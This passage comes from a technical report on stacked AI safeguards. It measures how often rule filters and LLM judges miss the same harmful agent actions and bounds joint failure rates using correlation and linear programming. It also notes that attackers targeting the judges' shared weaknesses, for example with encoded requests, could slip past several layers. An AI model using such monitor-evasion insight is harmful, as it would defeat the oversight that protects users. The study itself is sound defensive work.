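For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and the joint rate is 0.0518, so n = (−2.96)/(−2.25) = 1.32. The two judges are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For the rule filter and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the joint rate is 0.0125, so n = (−4.38)/(−2.13) = 2.06. Because n is above 2, this pair failed together slightly less often than independent layers would.

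Across all the pairs, the measure gives these ranges:

| Pair | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule filter and one judge (4 pairs) | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

The median phi correlation between two judges' misses was 0.34 with the first way of counting and 0.43 with the second. Between the rule filter's misses and a judge's, it was about 0.00 and 0.01, respectively. The association was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairings of the rule filter with a judge.

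Unlike phi, the number of equivalent layers accounts for how rare the misses are. At a phi of 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% are equivalent to 1.72 independent layers, but two that each miss 1% are equivalent to only 1.48.

When two layers overlap completely, n equals 1 only if their miss rates are the same. Otherwise the minimum is higher, and it rises as the rates move apart. For the rule filter and Opus the minimum is 1.06, which is close enough to 1 that the difference hardly matters. But Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions, and its pairs with the judges had minimums of 1.83 to 1.88. Complete overlap would have given these pairs almost the same n as the 1.91 to 1.97 Yang measured, so those values don't show that the layers are nearly independent. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each value of n.

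### Is "send to human review" a catch or a miss?

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 3 for the rule filter and 2 to 17 for each Claude judge. Nobody reviewed these actions in the study, so Yang calculated every result twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss. Five conclusions depended on which way it was counted.

| Question | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
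|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-5.5 miss a harmful action? | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| How strongly do its misses correlate with those of the other judges? | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| In how many of 12 comparisons does a rule-and-judge pair significantly beat a pair of judges? | 6 | 12 |
| How many actions that got past the other three judges does GPT-5.5 catch? | 21 | 13 |
| How many independent layers is a pair with GPT-5.5 worth? | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

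Yang describes all five as reversals, though several are changes of degree. For example, GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate of the four judges whether or not "review" counts as a catch, but its lead over Opus shrinks from nine percentage points to one when it doesn't. In all five cases, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better, because it credited the judge for passing the decision to somebody else.

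The two ways of counting also give the best and worst cases for a human reviewer whose dependence on the judge is unknown. Suppose the reviewer would miss 10% of the harmful actions, or 56 of the 560. Those 56 could include none or all of the 47 that GPT-5.5 sends to the reviewer, so the two together would let through between 8 and 55 actions, which are the 1.4% and 9.8% in the table. If the reviewer also missed 10% of the 47, about 13 actions would get through, or 2.3%. The true figure may well be higher than 2.3%, since the actions that a judge sends to a reviewer may be hard for a person too.

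A developer can have reviewers decide the escalated cases to measure how many they miss. Until then, only the figure that counts "review" as a miss does not depend on the reviewers' unmeasured performance.

### A better score that adds nothing

Developers usually report how well a gate does alone. To see whether this predicts what the gate adds to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges, collected the harmful actions that all three missed, and counted how many an extra layer caught. The table adds up the four counts, so it can include the same action more than once. "Review" counts as a miss.

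| Extra layer | Its own miss rate | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule filter plus a set of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule filter and a fourth judge miss about equally often, but the filter adds four times as many catches. If "review" counts as a catch, the gap narrows to 31 added catches against 21, because GPT-5.5 then misses few actions that another layer could stop.

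The cloud rules cut the rule filter's own miss rate by a fifth, so multiplying the layers' miss rates would give a risk estimate for the whole stack that is a fifth lower. But the stack let through the same actions as before. On the third collection, where the new rules had nearly all their effect, the four judges had already stopped every action that the rules newly caught.

In one of the four groups, the fourth judge caught nothing new, while the crude pattern list caught two new actions despite missing 85.7% of the total. The list still adds much less than the full rule filter, so it isn't a good layer.

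A layer must be effective as well as independent to be worth adding. The rule filter missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of the first two collections, whose authors had tuned or patched it, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third. Even if such a layer fails independently of its partner, it stops only about half of the harmful actions its partner misses. Yang initially concluded that a rule filter with a judge beats two judges, because it did so in all 12 comparisons on the second collection. On the third it did so in only one of 12, and Yang withdrew the claim.

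Haiku raised false alarms on 18 of the 379 harmless actions, Opus on 16 and Sonnet on 4. If the stack blocks an action whenever any of them flags it, it blocks between 18 and 38 harmless actions.

### No detected correlation is not independence

A test may find no significant association only because it has too little data. The seven joint misses of the rule filter and Opus are compatible with a joint miss rate between about a third and almost twice the product of their individual miss rates. Yang therefore also ran equivalence tests, in which independence must be shown rather than assumed.

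The main test uses the odds ratio, which is a judge's odds of missing an action that the rule filter also missed, divided by its odds of missing one that the filter caught. The ratio is 1 if the misses are independent. Yang required the 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2, and no rule pair met this standard. Three of the four pairs had so few joint misses that the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

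For a redundant pair, though, only the upper end of the interval is dangerous, because there joint misses are more common than independence predicts. The interval for the rule filter and Opus runs from 0.37 to 1.79, and the test failed because the two layers might fail together much less often than independent ones. The upper end is 1.35 with Sonnet, 2.32 with Haiku and 10 with GPT-5.5. There is therefore reasonable evidence that joint misses are not much more common than independence predicts for Opus and Sonnet, but little for Haiku and GPT-5.5.

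In a second test, Yang checked whether phi was below 0.30, the smallest correlation between jailbreak defences reported in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. All four rule pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which were strongly dependent, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang discarded the test because passing it could not establish independence.

An assessor can use the counts without deciding whether the layers are independent. For the rule filter and Opus, the upper end of the 95% interval for joint misses is 2.6%, nearly twice the product of their separate miss rates but a quarter of the 10.5% that the Fréchet bound allows. The 560 joint tests therefore support claiming a fourfold reduction in risk compared with Opus alone, on actions like these.

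Other actions could give a different result. No rule-and-judge pair failed together on any of the 129 harmful actions in the first collection, so it cannot be used to rank these pairs. Within each of the three collections, the 95% intervals for most rule pairs and judge pairs overlap, and the two groups separate clearly only in the pooled data.

The gap between the rule pairs and the judge pairs shrank on RedCode-Exec, a collection from another team. Of the 558 risky pieces of code Yang used from it, the rule filter missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rule pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main collections, and the judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19. Much of the rule pairs' overlap disappeared after Yang adjusted for case difficulty, but a deployed stack has to handle the difficult cases too.

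No one adapted the actions to the gates during the study. The joint miss rates are averages over fixed collections of actions, so they do not bound how often someone who targeted the gates' shared weaknesses would succeed.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service answered with the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of the 112 batches. In a further run with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main run. A Fréchet bound calculated from one run's miss rates may therefore be wrong for the next version of the same judge. The dependence between layers was steadier. In the new run, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and rule pairs were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

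### Other measurements of judges that err together

Using judges from different companies does not solve the problem of shared misses. Yang added a DeepSeek judge, and when "review" counted as a miss, pairing it with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. Pairing it with the rule filter gave the equivalent of 1.83.

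Judges' errors are also correlated on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average phi correlation between their errors was 0.39. The most strongly correlated pair, with a phi of 0.60, came from two different companies. Pairs from the same family averaged only about 0.05 more than other pairs.

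Kohli summarises this with the Kish effective sample size, a different measure from Yang's. It is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as precise as the panel's. For k judges with an average correlation r, it is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/r, about 2.6 here.

For a safeguard stack, the chance that every judge errs matters more than the precision of their average. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Putting the observed rate into Yang's formula gives about 2.6 equivalent layers. This happens to be close to the figure based on the precision of the average, but the two measure different things, so one cannot replace the other.

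Some of Kohli's questions have no clear answer. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a "shared error" may sometimes be a reasonable minority view. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

More accurate judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

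The errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The small models judged more independently but were often wrong, much like the rule filter on unfamiliar actions.

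Hossain and colleagues also found that a low average correlation can hide a serious shared weakness. In one experiment, they changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias had voted wrongly on up to 20% of the cases. The average correlation between the judges' votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

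Two earlier studies linked capability with shared mistakes. One, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often joint errors occur. That frequency is what matters for gates, because a gate that either stops or allows an action has only one way to miss.

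Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. If the effect carries over to actions, a judge may be more lenient towards an agent built on a similar model. Yang's fixed collections could not reveal such a dependence between judge and agent.

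It is less clear why the judges err together. To see how much of the overlap comes from hard cases, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers the score included and how "review" was counted. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the exact share, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a common flaw in the models.

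Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of shared errors that needs no labelled test cases. They measured how much one model's answers help a compression program shorten another's, after allowing for which characters each model uses. They compared this with how often pairs among 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After correction for chance, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. The association was modest but in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A developer could use such a measure to shortlist pairs for joint testing, but even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

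## Three AI judges: bounding a triple failure from pairwise counts

If layers overlap strongly, testing them in pairs can show almost exactly how often three of them fail together. Yang also counted the actions that three judges missed together, so this can be checked. The example below uses Opus, Haiku and Sonnet, and counts "review" as a miss.

Of the 560 harmful actions, Opus missed 61, Haiku 76 and Sonnet 107. Opus and Haiku both missed 35, Haiku and Sonnet 52, and Opus and Sonnet 53. Suppose an assessor has these six counts but does not know how many actions all three judges missed.

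The three separate counts allow anything from 0 to 61 triple misses. If the judges failed independently, there would be fewer than two.

The pair counts give both an upper and a lower bound on the number of triple misses. Opus and Haiku missed 35 of the same actions, so all three judges missed at most 35. Of the 61 actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed 35 and Sonnet also missed 53. These add up to 88, which is 27 more than 61, so Haiku and Sonnet must have missed at least 27 of the same actions within those 61. The number of triple misses is therefore between 27 and 35, or 4.8% to 6.3% of the harmful actions, and Yang counted 32.

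If "review" counts as a catch instead, the same reasoning gives 19 to 29, and Yang counted 26.

### Eight unknowns and seven equations

The argument about Opus's misses is a shortcut for a general method. Each action belongs to one of eight groups, depending on which of the three judges missed it. The six counts and the total of 560 give seven equations for the sizes of these groups, so the number of triple misses, t, determines the other seven sizes.

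| Judges that missed the action | Number of actions | If t = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | t | 32 |
| Opus and Haiku only | 35 − t | 3 |
| Haiku and Sonnet only | 52 − t | 20 |
| Opus and Sonnet only | 53 − t | 21 |
| Opus only | t − 27 | 5 |
| Haiku only | t − 11 | 21 |
| Sonnet only | t + 2 | 34 |
| None | 456 − t | 424 |

No group can have a negative size, so the second row requires t to be at most 35 and the fifth requires it to be at least 27. The other rows give looser bounds.

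This is a small linear program, in which the sizes of the groups are the unknowns and the known counts are equations that they must satisfy. Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, credit Hailperin with this formulation, which he published in 1965. In their notation, x_S is the probability that exactly the events in the set S happen. For each set Q whose joint probability p_Q is known, the program requires

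sum of x_S over all sets S that contain Q = p_Q, with every x_S ≥ 0.

For example, if Q contains Opus and Haiku, the sum covers the groups "all three" and "Opus and Haiku only", and it must equal 35 out of 560.

The constraints stay the same whichever misses let harmful actions through. If harmful actions get through only when all three judges miss them, the program maximises and minimises the first row of the table. If a majority vote decides, the program does the same for the sum of the first four rows, 140 − 2t. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms might block an action only when all three judges say "block". A single miss would then let a harmful action through, and the quantity to bound would be 104 + t.

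| A harmful action gets through if | Separate counts only | With pair counts | Yang's data | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three judges miss it | 0 to 61 | 27 to 35 | 32 | 1.6 |
| at least two miss it | 0 to 122 | 70 to 86 | 76 | 31 |
| at least one misses it | 107 to 244 | 131 to 139 | 136 | 211 |

Assuming independence gives a figure outside the interval in all three rows. The figure is too low by a factor of 20 for three redundant judges and too high by more than half when a single miss is enough for the safeguard to fail.

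The intervals in the third column are sharp, because at both t = 27 and t = 35 every group has a size of zero or more and the groups add up to all six of Yang's counts. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017), by a different Yang, proves in general that a bound is the best possible exactly when some set of events attains it.

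Pair counts do not always help this much. The lower limit of 27 exists because Opus shares most of its misses with Sonnet and more than half with Haiku. If each pair had instead overlapped as much as independence predicts (about 8 actions for Opus and Haiku, 12 for Opus and Sonnet, and 15 for Haiku and Sonnet), the number of triple misses could be anything from 0 to 8. So three layers that are independent in every pair could still fail together five times as often as the product of their miss rates.

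The upper limit is often more useful because it applies to any larger stack that contains the pair. Only 7 of the 560 actions got past both the rule filter and Opus, so if an action gets through only when every layer misses it, no stack that includes both can let more than 7 through. Replacing Sonnet with the rule filter cuts the joint misses from at least 27 to at most 7, and the assessor can establish this without testing the new trio.

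### Formulas for "at least one fails"

Engineers worked out formulas for OR gates long before they could easily solve linear programs. Let S₁ be the sum of the separate failure probabilities and S₂ the sum of the joint failure probabilities of all the pairs. The simplest formula that uses pairs is one of Bonferroni's inequalities, from the 1930s:

P(at least one fails) ≥ S₁ − S₂.

If k layers fail on a case, S₁ counts that case k times and S₂ counts it k(k − 1)/2 times, once for each pair of failed layers. The difference is 1 when k is 1 or 2, 0 when k is 3, and negative for larger k. So S₁ − S₂ never counts a case more than once.

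The formula works badly when many layers fail together. Suppose ten layers each fail 10% of the time and always on the same cases. Then S₁ is 1 and S₂ is 4.5, so the lower limit is −3.5, although the true probability is 0.1. In 1967, Dawson and Sankoff found the best possible lower limit given only S₁ and S₂, and for these ten layers it is exactly 0.1.

For the upper limit, Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982) gave a formula that subtracts only some of the pairs. Draw each layer as a point and join pairs of points with lines, so that the lines connect all the points without forming a loop. Then

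P(at least one fails) ≤ S₁ − (sum of the joint probabilities of the joined pairs).

When k layers fail, at most k − 1 lines can connect them without forming a loop, so the formula still counts the case at least once. The best choice of lines has the largest sum of pair probabilities, which for three layers means subtracting the two largest.

For the three judges, the upper limit is 244 − 53 − 52 = 139, the same as the linear program's. But Bonferroni's lower limit is 244 − 140 = 104, well below the program's 131.

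Ditlevsen's bounds (1979), which structural engineers use widely, improve the lower limit by adding the layers one at a time. Each new layer contributes only the failures that it cannot share with the layers before it. If Pᵢ is the failure probability of layer i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that layers i and j both fail, the limits are:

lower = P₁ + the sum, for each later layer i, of max(0, Pᵢ − the sum of Pᵢⱼ over earlier layers j)

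upper = P₁ + the sum, for each later layer i, of (Pᵢ − the largest Pᵢⱼ among earlier layers j).

The limits depend on the order in which the analyst adds the layers. Starting with Sonnet, then adding Haiku and then Opus, gives a lower limit of 107 + (76 − 52) + 0 = 131. Opus adds nothing to this limit because it shares 53 misses with Sonnet and 35 with Haiku, which together exceed its total of 61. The order Opus, Haiku, Sonnet gives a lower limit of 61 + 41 + 2 = 104. The other orders give 104, 115 or 131. The upper limit is 139 or 156, depending on the order. Every order gives valid limits, though some are looser than others.

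The same formulas work for AND gates if the analyst counts successes, because all three judges miss an action exactly when none of them stops it. Opus stops 499 actions, Haiku 484 and Sonnet 453. Opus and Haiku both stop 458, and Opus and Sonnet both stop 445. By the Hunter–Worsley formula, the number of actions that at least one judge stops is at most 499 + 484 + 453 − 458 − 445 = 533, so all three must miss at least 27.

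### The care robot's 0.830

Bensalem and colleagues also calculate a figure from pairwise data for their care robot, which is safe only if none of its three layers fails. The layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time, and in this calculation each pair fails together 2% of the time. Based on the individual failure rates alone, the probability that no layer fails is between 0.77 and 0.90.

With the pair rates, S₁ is 0.23 and S₂ is 0.06. The probability that at least one layer fails is at least 0.17 by Bonferroni's inequality and at most 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19 by the Hunter–Worsley bound. The probability that no layer fails is therefore between 0.81 and 0.83. The linear program gives the same interval, so the interval is sharp. The probability is 0.83 if the three layers never all fail at once, and 0.81 if every joint failure of two layers is a failure of all three.

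The 0.830 that Bensalem and colleagues present as a guaranteed minimum is actually a maximum. Their formula, written with a "≥" sign in front, adds all three pair rates to 0.770, the minimum from the separate rates. Bonferroni's S₁ − S₂ is a lower limit on the probability that at least one judge fails, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper limit on the probability that none does.

The paper's table contains a counterexample. At a triple failure rate of 0.4%, it lists the exact probability of safety as 0.826, below the supposed minimum. The correct minimum uses only the two largest pair rates, which gives 0.770 + 0.04 = 0.81.

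The error grows with the pair rate. Bensalem and colleagues say that the formula is a valid lower bound for any pair rate up to 7.7%, where it would reach 1. But the user-intent layer fails only 5% of the time, so it and another layer cannot both fail more often than that. At a pair rate of 5%, the formula gives 0.92, although the operating-conditions layer alone succeeds only 90% of the time.

They warn readers not to rely on the figure because a higher pair rate makes it look better while the true risk increases. That would be right for redundant layers, but this robot needs every layer, so more overlap between failures makes it safer if each layer's failure rate stays the same. At a pair rate of 3%, the probability that no layer fails rises to between 0.83 and 0.85.

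The same table also lists 0.857 for the favourable case in which the user-intent layer removes troublesome plans. That figure is outside the interval from 0.81 to 0.83, so it cannot apply to the same robot.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest that Salako's method could raise the minimum of 0.770, because the motion-control and user-intent layers do not share a model and their joint failures might be easier to bound. If those two layers fail independently, they fail together in 0.4% of runs, and the minimum rises only to 0.774. An upper limit on their joint failures would not raise the minimum, because the worst case for this robot is that failures never overlap.

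### More layers, more unknowns

Adding a layer doubles the number of unknowns, because it splits every existing group into the cases the new layer misses and the cases it stops. The number of pair counts grows much more slowly. With four layers, the total, the single-layer counts and the pair counts give 11 equations for 16 unknowns, and with ten layers they give 56 equations for 1,024.

Pair counts are therefore less informative about larger stacks. GPT-5.5 missed 55 of the 560 actions. Opus also missed 27 of those 55, Haiku 31 and Sonnet 32. Given these figures and the six counts above, the number of actions that all four judges missed can be anything from 0 to 27, whereas the lower limit for three judges was 27.

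Counts for three judges at a time restore most of the precision. Yang's figures on what a fourth judge adds imply that the four possible trios missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 actions. Every trio also missed any action that all four judges missed, so all four missed at most 19. The linear program gives a minimum of at least 16, however the counts are assigned to the trios that include GPT-5.5. Yang counted 19 actions that all four judges missed.

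Structural engineers encounter the same pattern. Song and Der Kiureghian (2003), in *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*, proposed the method for systems such as trusses and electrical substations. Formulas based on pairs already existed for series systems, but not for systems that mix AND and OR gates. The linear program handles any arrangement, does not depend on the order of the components, and gives the narrowest interval that the data allow. It also accepts incomplete data and inequalities, such as a part failing at most 1% of the time.

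One of their examples is a substation with 12 components in an earthquake. The same shaking affects every component, so their failures are strongly dependent. The substation can fail through 25 different combinations of component failures. Song, in *Topics in Structural Reliability*, a set of lecture notes, gives these intervals for the probability that it fails:

| Known failure probabilities | All components known | Nothing known about one circuit breaker |
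|---|---|---|
| Single components | almost 0 to 0.202 | almost 0 to 0.202 |
| Also pairs | 0.044 to 0.146 | 0.027 to 0.147 |
| Also triples | 0.062 to 0.094 | 0.040 to 0.136 |

A simulation that used the full model of the earthquake gave 0.075. Even with data on every triple, the upper limit is about a quarter higher. Having no information about the breaker that ties the two halves of the substation together, however, barely changes the intervals.

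An ordinary computer can easily calculate bounds for a safeguard stack with ten layers, but the calculation soon becomes impossible for larger systems. Song's example, a network of four substations with 59 components, would need about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ unknowns. The analyst can instead treat groups of components as single "super-components", bound those first, and use the results as limits in a program for the whole network. This reduces the task to 35 linear programs, the largest with 32,768 unknowns.

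Chang and Mori (2014), in *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming*, object that choosing suitable groups can be difficult or even impossible for a general system, and they propose a relaxed linear program instead. Boros and Lee study relaxations that merge unknowns, for example by tracking only how many events happen together with each event. For 18 events, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 262,000 to 324, but the limits are looser. In random trials with one such program, the upper limit on the probability of at least one event was on average 3.5% too high with 7 events and 13.7% too high with 18. The limits from a relaxation are still valid, so an assessor can use them safely.

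### When the counts are estimates

The interval from 27 to 35 is exact for Yang's 560 actions. An assessor usually wants the miss rate on future actions of the same kind, and the counts give only an estimate of that rate.

For three redundant judges, the upper limit on how often all three miss matters most. Opus and Haiku both missed 35 of the 560 actions, or 6.3%, and the 95% interval around this rate reaches about 8.6%. All three judges can miss an action only if these two do, so the cautious claim is that all three miss at most about 8.6% of such actions. Yang's direct count of 32 triple misses gives an interval of about 4% to 8%. This hardly improves the upper limit, because sampling error now causes more uncertainty than the unknown overlap does. Testing more actions would help this assessor more than a three-way count on the same ones.

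The assessor should also allow for having picked the smallest of three pair counts. The smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so its interval is more likely to miss the true rate.

The lower limit is less reliable because it combines three counts, and how much less depends on how the assessor collected them. If all three come from the same 560 actions, their errors partly cancel, and the limit of 27 has a standard error of about 6. If the Opus–Haiku overlap, the Opus–Sonnet overlap and Opus's own miss rate come from three separate samples of 560 actions, the standard error is about 12. Two standard errors below 27 is then only about 4, so the pair counts are only weak evidence that triple misses happen at all.

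Errors add up in the same way for the robot. If each of its three separate rates and three pair rates could be off by one percentage point, the minimum probability of safety could fall by as much as five points, from 0.81 to 0.76, because the formula uses all three separate rates and two of the pair rates. Exact separate rates alone would guarantee a higher minimum, 0.77.

Bensalem and colleagues call this widening an open problem. The final interval widens with each layer, and the confidence in it depends on how the estimation errors are related. They add that the steps of a language model agent depend on what came before, so the usual formulas for sampling error, which assume independent observations, may not apply.

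One cautious solution is to replace each equation in the linear program with a range. Six 95% intervals, one for each count, might all be right only 70% of the time, since their errors could occur on different occasions. To be 95% confident in all six at once, the assessor needs an interval of about 99.2% for each, because the upper limit for an OR gate is the sum of the intervals' chances of being wrong.

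Ranges also help when the counts contradict each other. Suppose another team tested Haiku and Sonnet on different actions and reported only 20 joint misses. The Opus counts imply that Haiku and Sonnet share at least 27, so no table could fit all the counts, and the linear program would have no solution. If letting each count vary within its interval produces a solution, sampling error can explain the conflict. If there is still no solution, the counts probably describe different kinds of actions or different versions of the judges, and the assessor should not combine them.

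## Sixty-seven language models that fail on the same problems: what correlation can and cannot tell

An assessor without counts of joint misses may still know roughly how strongly two layers' failures correlate, and even a rough range can greatly narrow the bounds on the joint miss rate. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases. By the identity for phi, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09 × phi. If phi is between 0 and 0.3, the joint miss rate is between 1% and 3.7%, whereas the individual miss rates alone allow anything from 0% to 10%.

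| What the assessor knows | Joint misses if each layer misses 10% | Joint misses if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the miss rates | 0% to 10% | 0% to 1% |
| The dependence is not negative | 1% to 10% | 0.01% to 1% |
| Phi is between 0 and 0.3 | 1% to 3.7% | 0.01% to 0.31% |
| The layers are independent | 1% | 0.01% |

A safety claim depends on the upper end of the interval, and only an upper limit on phi lowers that end. Assuming that the dependence is not negative raises only the lower end. If that assumption is wrong, the assessor has overstated the lowest possible risk, which does little damage.

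A ceiling on phi needs evidence. A ceiling of 0.3 would be too low for many pairs of AI judges, since the median phi between Yang's judges was higher than that however "review" was counted. The same ceiling also helps less with better layers. It allows two layers to miss together at up to 3.7 times the product of their miss rates when each misses 10%, but up to 31 times when each misses 1%.

### When negative dependence is implausible

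The usual argument for non-negative dependence is that some cases are harder than others for everyone, as with the two valves that shared good and bad conditions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum on N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote decides the output.

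For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on x. If two programs come from programmers picked at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the failure rates would give the squared average. The variance, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, is the extra risk.

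Suppose that 80% of harmful requests are ordinary and 20% use an odd encoding. Each AI judge misses 5% of the ordinary requests and 30% of the encoded ones, or 10% overall. If the judges' errors are independent within each type of request, two judges both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 2% of requests, twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. Three judges all miss 0.55%, more than five times the expected 0.1%. This can happen even if the judges share no components.

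A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. So in this model, separately developed programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The average is over all the pairs that the programmers might have written, and a particular pair can fail together less often than that.

Phi is the variance of θ divided by (average of θ) × (1 − average of θ), which is 0.11 for the judges above. Phi can mislead an assessor who expects attacks. If an attacker sends only encoded requests, all the cases are equally hard, so the variance and phi are zero. The two judges are then independent, but 9% of the requests get past both of them instead of 2%. A range for phi is useful only together with miss rates for the same mix of cases.

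*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the extra term becomes the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. Suppose a filter that decodes text before checking it replaces one of the two judges. The filter misses 12% of ordinary requests but only 2% of encoded ones, so it too misses 10% overall. If the judge and the filter fail independently within each kind of request, 0.6% of requests get past both, less than the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker gains nothing by choosing one kind of request, because the rate is 0.6% for both ordinary requests (0.05 × 0.12) and encoded ones (0.30 × 0.02).

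Littlewood and Miller describe such better-than-independent behaviour as theoretically possible, and developers can't count on achieving it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which applies the model to AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives a condition under which the assumption is safe. The covariance cannot be negative if a single kind of difficulty makes both layers worse. This condition is plausible for two language models trained on similar text, or for two people who read the same summary. It is doubtful if developers built one layer to cover the other's weak spots, or repaired one using the cases that got past the other. Ghanem adds that independence is a property of a pair of layers, so a verifier may be independent of one model and correlated with another. A person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

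### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted.

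Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%.

But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently at their measured rates. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed. All the shared faults analysed by then involved versions from both universities.

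Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that also occurred in others.

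Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, and did not claim that it fails to work. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. In a follow-up analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) judged that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would not reduce the shared failures much.

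By 2001 the argument had shifted from whether software versions fail independently to how far they depart from independence. In a review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more. They also considered the actual level of dependence hard to assess.

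AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same missile program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131, about two thirds fewer. If the versions had failed independently, a majority vote of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs.

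In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found a partial gain, on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When the solutions all came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

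### Seventeen problems that defeat every model

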